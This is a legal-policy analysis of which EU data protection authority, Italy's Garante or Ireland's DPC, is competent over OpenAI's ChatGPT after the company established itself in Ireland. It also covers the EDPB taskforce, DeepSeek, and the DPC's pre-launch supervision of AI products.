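Paragraph 31 supports the court because it expressly covers proceedings that began before the company had a main establishment in the EEA. It says that such a proceeding "will continue" under the new lead authority, which makes little sense if that authority has no power over its subject. Paragraph 34 also supports the court. In it, the EDPB concluded that if a company closes its only EEA establishment during a case, the processing "cannot be considered as cross border any more". So the EDPB seems to judge whether processing is cross-border by the company's situation at the time of the decision, even though the conduct under investigation is in the past.

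The court therefore interprets the Opinion better, but Christakis and Monga interpret the GDPR better. Where the Opinion conflicts with the GDPR, the GDPR prevails because the Opinion is only soft law. Applied consistently, however, their argument leaves the case with the Garante, while the court's sends it to the DPC. The case is left without an authority only if one institution follows the court in excluding the Garante and another follows Christakis and Monga in excluding the DPC. That could happen, since a Rome judgment does not bind the DPC or the Irish courts.

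The unreported data breach shows the difference. The 72-hour deadline for reporting it to the Garante passed on 23 March 2023, and any report after that would have been late.

- On the Garante's reading, the breach was complete that day and the Garante decides.
- On the court's reading, the date of the breach is irrelevant. The Garante had not issued a final decision by 15 February 2024, so the case goes to the DPC, and the Garante can object to the DPC's draft. The DPC would then have to decide whether OpenAI was wrong to report the breach only to the DPC.
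- On Christakis and Monga's reading, the DPC has no power over the breach, because there was no Irish establishment at the time. The Garante should decide it, but if the judgment stands, nobody can.

Under all three readings, the DPC is the competent authority for a breach still continuing in 2024, such as ChatGPT's inaccurate output. But if the critics are right that a lead authority has no power over anything that happened before the establishment existed, the DPC could punish only the inaccuracies since 15 February 2024, and the Garante would need a separate case for the earlier ones. In practice, the Garante sent the DPC the whole charge.

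### Appeal, the EU's Court of Justice and the new regulation

To challenge the judgment, the Garante would have to appeal directly to the Corte di Cassazione, because Italian law provides no intermediate appeal in these cases. The Corte di Cassazione (2026) ruled on such an appeal in another dispute with the Garante, over a judgment from Milan. PPC Land wrote in June 2026 that the Garante might still appeal in the OpenAI case, but no report has emerged that it did.

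The Rome court decided the case without referring a question to the EU's Court of Justice. Christakis and Monga think the law is unsettled enough to justify a referral. A first-instance court may choose whether to refer a question, but a supreme court generally must if the answer is unclear and the case depends on it. An appeal would therefore have improved the chances of an answer for the whole EU.

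A regulation on GDPR procedure that the EU adopted in November 2025 is unlikely to help. The European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) gives an authority that receives a cross-border complaint six weeks to send it to the presumed lead authority. That authority then has six weeks to confirm its competence or, if authorities disagree about which of them is competent for the main establishment, refer the dispute to the EDPB. These deadlines should make it clear sooner which authority is in charge of a complaint, but neither the recitals nor the rules on complaints address an establishment created in the middle of a case.

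The regulation cannot help the Italian case in any event. It applies from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross-Border Processing Complaints* (2025), and its rules on cooperation between authorities exclude investigations already under way when it entered into force. It would be quicker for a national authority to ask the EDPB directly, as France and Sweden did in 2019, whether the Opinion covers completed infringements.

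## What was left for the taskforce, and what has Ireland done since?

On 16 January 2024, a month before the DPC became lead authority for ChatGPT, the EDPB specified what its ChatGPT Taskforce was supposed to do. According to the EDPB, the group was to:

- exchange information about the authorities' dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement work on ChatGPT
- help the authorities coordinate their public statements about that work
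- quickly identify the issues on which they needed a common approach

The EDPB also decided to publish a report on the taskforce's interim results, but it gave the taskforce no power to make decisions about OpenAI. The mandate suited a situation that was about to end, in which several authorities were investigating the company separately.

The Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of ‘ChatGPT taskforce’* reported that the authorities voted 18 to 12 against extending the taskforce's remit beyond ChatGPT to other generative AI tools. They probably voted at the same January meeting, since the EDPB (2024) had listed the taskforce's mandate and "work on generative AI" as a single agenda item.

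After 15 February, the taskforce dealt mainly with events before that date. The law firm William Fry noted in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* that the taskforce's report covered investigations between November 2022 and February 2024, and that several of them were still open. Under Opinion 8/2019, the national authorities should have been handing these cases to the Irish authority. The taskforce could still help them do so consistently and coordinate on any cases about completed infringements that they thought they could keep.

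### A questionnaire and a report that bound nobody

The taskforce's most practical product was a common list of questions, which several authorities sent to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. The questions covered OpenAI's legal basis for processing personal data, what it told people, how it secured the data, how long it kept the data and how it handled people's rights. The common list made the answers easier for the authorities to compare, and saved OpenAI from answering slightly different questions for each country.

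The taskforce published the questionnaire as an annex to its report in May 2024. The law firm Philip Lee describes it as five pages of very detailed questions and recommends it to other companies as a guide to how regulators think. By then OpenAI had a lead authority that could ask its own questions, so the questionnaire's most lasting use may have been as a guide for other companies.

The taskforce's report was not binding, so an authority could reject its views without breaking any rule. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), those views were preliminary and did not prejudge the outcome of each authority's own investigation. The report had less weight than Opinion 8/2019 and far less than a binding decision under Article 65, though authorities could still cite it, as the Garante did.

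### What the other authorities gained under Article 60

Once the DPC became lead authority, the other authorities could no longer fine OpenAI themselves, but they gained the right to object formally to the DPC's draft decisions under Article 60. In the taskforce, they could only argue when they disagreed with a colleague. The EDPB can now also overrule the DPC if an objection is not resolved.

The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) lists the legal basis for processing, information for users, the reporting of data breaches and the size of fines among the most frequent subjects of such objections. All four were at issue in the Italian case, so the Garante would have had several grounds for objecting if the DPC had drafted a milder decision on the same facts.

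An authority can also object to what the DPC has left out. The DPC sued the EDPB over this point and lost. According to Arthur Cox's summary of the judgment, an objection may address the scope of an investigation, and the EDPB can then direct the lead authority to widen it and, if necessary, to investigate again and produce another draft. If the DPC drafted a decision about ChatGPT's inaccurate output but ignored the legal basis for training, the Garante, which had sent both questions to the DPC, could ask the EDPB to make the DPC examine the legal basis too.

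No Irish draft decision on OpenAI has become public, and without one the other authorities have nothing to object to. The taskforce was weaker, but its members could exchange information without waiting for a draft.

### DeepSeek and the wider taskforce

DeepSeek's chatbot led the EDPB to widen the taskforce after all in February 2025. On 30 January the Garante had ordered the companies behind the chatbot to limit their processing of Italian users' data. According to the minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), held on 11 February, other authorities were also looking into DeepSeek, and one pointed out that noyb had filed several complaints about transfers of personal data to companies in China.

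The members agreed that the taskforce should cover AI enforcement and that they would use it to coordinate on DeepSeek. The next day the EDPB (2025) announced that it had decided to "extend the scope of the ChatGPT task force to AI enforcement". The announcement's headline is slightly misleading because it refers to creating a taskforce, when the EDPB had expanded the existing one.

The EDPB also decided to set up a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive matters. According to the minutes, the team would not limit the authorities' powers to act, so an authority could still impose a ban before the others had discussed it. The Garante had done this with ChatGPT in 2023 and had just done something similar with DeepSeek.

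After the meeting, an EDPB spokesperson said that several authorities had already taken action on DeepSeek and that more might follow (The Star, *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says*, 2025).

DeepSeek is in the same legal position as OpenAI was before February 2024, so the dozen or so investigations that Christakis and Monga counted could each end in a different decision about the same chatbot. The investigators can at least share evidence and agree on questions in the taskforce, as they did for OpenAI. If they still disagree about the law, they can ask the EDPB for a general opinion, but nobody can merge their cases.

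In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) listed DeepSeek, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta and others, among the companies whose AI it had supervised. This does not make Ireland the lead authority for DeepSeek, since Article 55 lets the DPC act on behalf of people in Ireland whether or not it is the lead authority.

### What the DPC has done about OpenAI

One question the Garante sent to Dublin was whether OpenAI could rely on "legitimate interest" to train its models. The DPC had meanwhile asked the EDPB for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models in general, and the EDPB issued Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. The EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can justify training, provided the company needs the personal data for a legitimate purpose and people's rights do not outweigh its interest. This gave the DPC a common European test to apply, but the EDPB did not decide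 whether OpenAI passes it.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) can apply such a test in two ways. It can open an inquiry, which may lead to a binding decision and a fine. Or it can use what it calls supervision, in which it discusses a product with the company, often before launch, and recommends changes. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as a voluntary model and a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from formal inquiries.

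The best-documented case of the Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervising OpenAI concerns ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant table. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025*, OpenAI told the regulator in February 2025 that it planned to launch the product in the EU. The DPC reviewed OpenAI's data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks of its data processing, and asked for a technical demonstration of the system's back end to see the safeguards for itself.

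The DPC concluded that OpenAI needed to explain ChatGPT Agent better to users. OpenAI revised the safety and privacy section of a help article, linked to it from the screens that introduce the agent, and added a warning that users should monitor an agent with so much authority to act for them. It launched the agent in the EU in July 2025.

All the changes the DPC reported concern information for users. The DPC may have found the agent's technical safeguards adequate, or it may have discussed them without publishing the details. The launch does not amount to official approval. The DPC wrote in its account of Meta's AI training that, "as with all its engagements", it had not approved that processing or found it compliant.

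It obtained more substantial changes from two other companies, while a third became the subject of an inquiry:

| Company | Product or plan | What the DPC did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent | Supervision before launch | Clearer information for users |
| Meta | Training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram content | Supervision; asked for a pause in June 2024 | Pause, longer notice, easier objections, filters and de-identification |
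| LinkedIn | Training on members' data | Supervision before training began | Less data from a shorter period, better protection for minors, filters for sensitive content |
| X | Training on users' public posts | Inquiry announced in spring 2025 | None by the end of 2025 |

The X case was the only one of the three new inquiries announced in 2025 that concerned AI training. The other two were about TikTok's data transfers to China and the security of children's health records at an Irish hospital. The DPC did not mention an inquiry into OpenAI when it published its AI report in September 2026, or in its statement on AI agents that December. Its account of ChatGPT Agent also did not refer to the file the Garante had sent to Dublin. It is therefore unclear whether the DPC is formally investigating the questions in that file, more than a year and a half after Italy announced the transfer.

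### The complaint that Ireland settles too much

Critics have long accused the DPC of being slow and of avoiding decisions, and some of its own figures support them. By September 2023, 83% of the 1,097 cross-border complaints it had concluded as lead authority had ended in an "amicable resolution", meaning a settlement between the company and the complainant. The campaign group Ekō quoted this figure in 2026 when criticising the DPC's handling of a Norwegian complaint against Meta.

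The complainant had objected in 2024 to Meta's use of their data for direct marketing. In April 2026 the DPC sent them a letter asking them to consider a settlement. Most of the letter was a statement from Meta. The complainant refused. Ekō's campaigner Eoin Dubsky argued that if the DPC saw no merit in the complaint, it should reach that conclusion formally so that someone could challenge it. Ekō also argued that, under EDPB guidelines, settlement is unsuitable when a problem is systemic and affects many people.

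Ekō is not neutral, because its own members had filed the complaints, but its argument also applies to the Dutch complaint about ChatGPT. The settlement of that complaint left open how much of a person's training data OpenAI must find, which affects far more people than the complainant. Unlike the Norwegian complainant, who refused to settle, the Dutch one stopped responding.

A settlement can still be the better result for an individual. A formal decision might have taken years and brought the Dutch complainant little more than the data and promises that OpenAI gave them. Settling mainly disadvantages other people with the same question, who have to start again with their own complaints.

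The DPC appears to have worked faster in 2025 while still settling many complaints. It concluded 208 cross-border complaints, 43% more than in 2024. The number of settlements it notified through the Article 60 procedure rose by 41%, from 115 to 163.

Formal investigations are slower. Arthur Cox reports that the DPC had 87 statutory inquiries open at the end of 2025, 53 of them cross-border. The DPC issued ten final decisions that year. Even if each decision closed one inquiry and the DPC opened no new ones, clearing the open inquiries at that pace would take more than eight years. This is a crude estimate, and the pace may pick up, since the DPC also issued 92 provisional decisions in 2025.

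The accusation that the DPC is lenient is harder to support. It has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, including €530 million against TikTok in 2025. The other European authorities reached consensus on the TikTok decision. However, that one case accounted for nearly all of the 2025 fines, and the overall total is weak evidence of how strictly the DPC treats the many companies it never fines.

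### The case for stepping in early

The DPC tells its critics that it can do more good by acting before a product launches than by punishing the company years later. Formal decisions also take longer when companies fight them, and the DPC reported a rise in lawsuits over its cross-border inquiries in 2025. TikTok has appealed against its fine.

Supervision takes up a lot of the DPC's time. In 2025 it recorded 1,222 supervision engagements, of which 498 were with the multinational technology sector. It counted 352 of these as directly related to technology companies, and had initiated 57% of them itself. The DPC says that between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with companies about the creation, launch or deployment of about 180 AI products and services, and that most of these engagements led to recommendations.

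These numbers measure activity, which the DPC has an obvious interest in presenting as success. Some companies might have made the same changes anyway, perhaps because they feared an inquiry. Companies can also agree to a clearer notice more easily than they can give up data they want for training. The best evidence for early supervision is therefore the cases in which a company gave up or postponed something valuable, such as Meta's pause in 2024 and LinkedIn's decision to use less data.

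A stronger example came on 4 December 2026, when the Data Protection Commission (DPC) disclosed in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train their models on data that their AI agents or similar tools would extract from private messages. The DPC told them that this would violate the GDPR, partly because it would also expose people who had merely written to someone with an agent and knew nothing about it. The companies committed not to do it. Several companies also committed not to train on especially sensitive data, such as health information, although the DPC's discussions on that subject are continuing.

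If the companies keep their word, the DPC has prevented an intrusion that a later fine could not have undone, because removing someone's messages from a trained model is difficult at best. An inquiry would probably have taken too long to prevent it.

The DPC did not name the companies. It described them as global technology companies for which it is the lead authority, which fits OpenAI but also many others. OpenAI's users therefore cannot tell from the statement whether the company had planned to train on their private messages or has promised not to.

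The DPC also did not publish the commitments, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies keep them. The DPC said it would take further regulatory action where necessary.
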